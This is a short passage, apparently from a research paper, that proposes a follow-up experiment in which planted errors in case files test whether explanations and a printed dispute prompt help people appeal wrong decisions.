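A follow-up experiment could give each participant a case file and plant an error in half of the files. If explanations work as a safeguard, they should make people whose files contain an error more likely to appeal and everyone else less likely. Researchers could also test whether it helps to print a question such as "Is this breach yours?" beside each answer, along with the deadline for disputing it.
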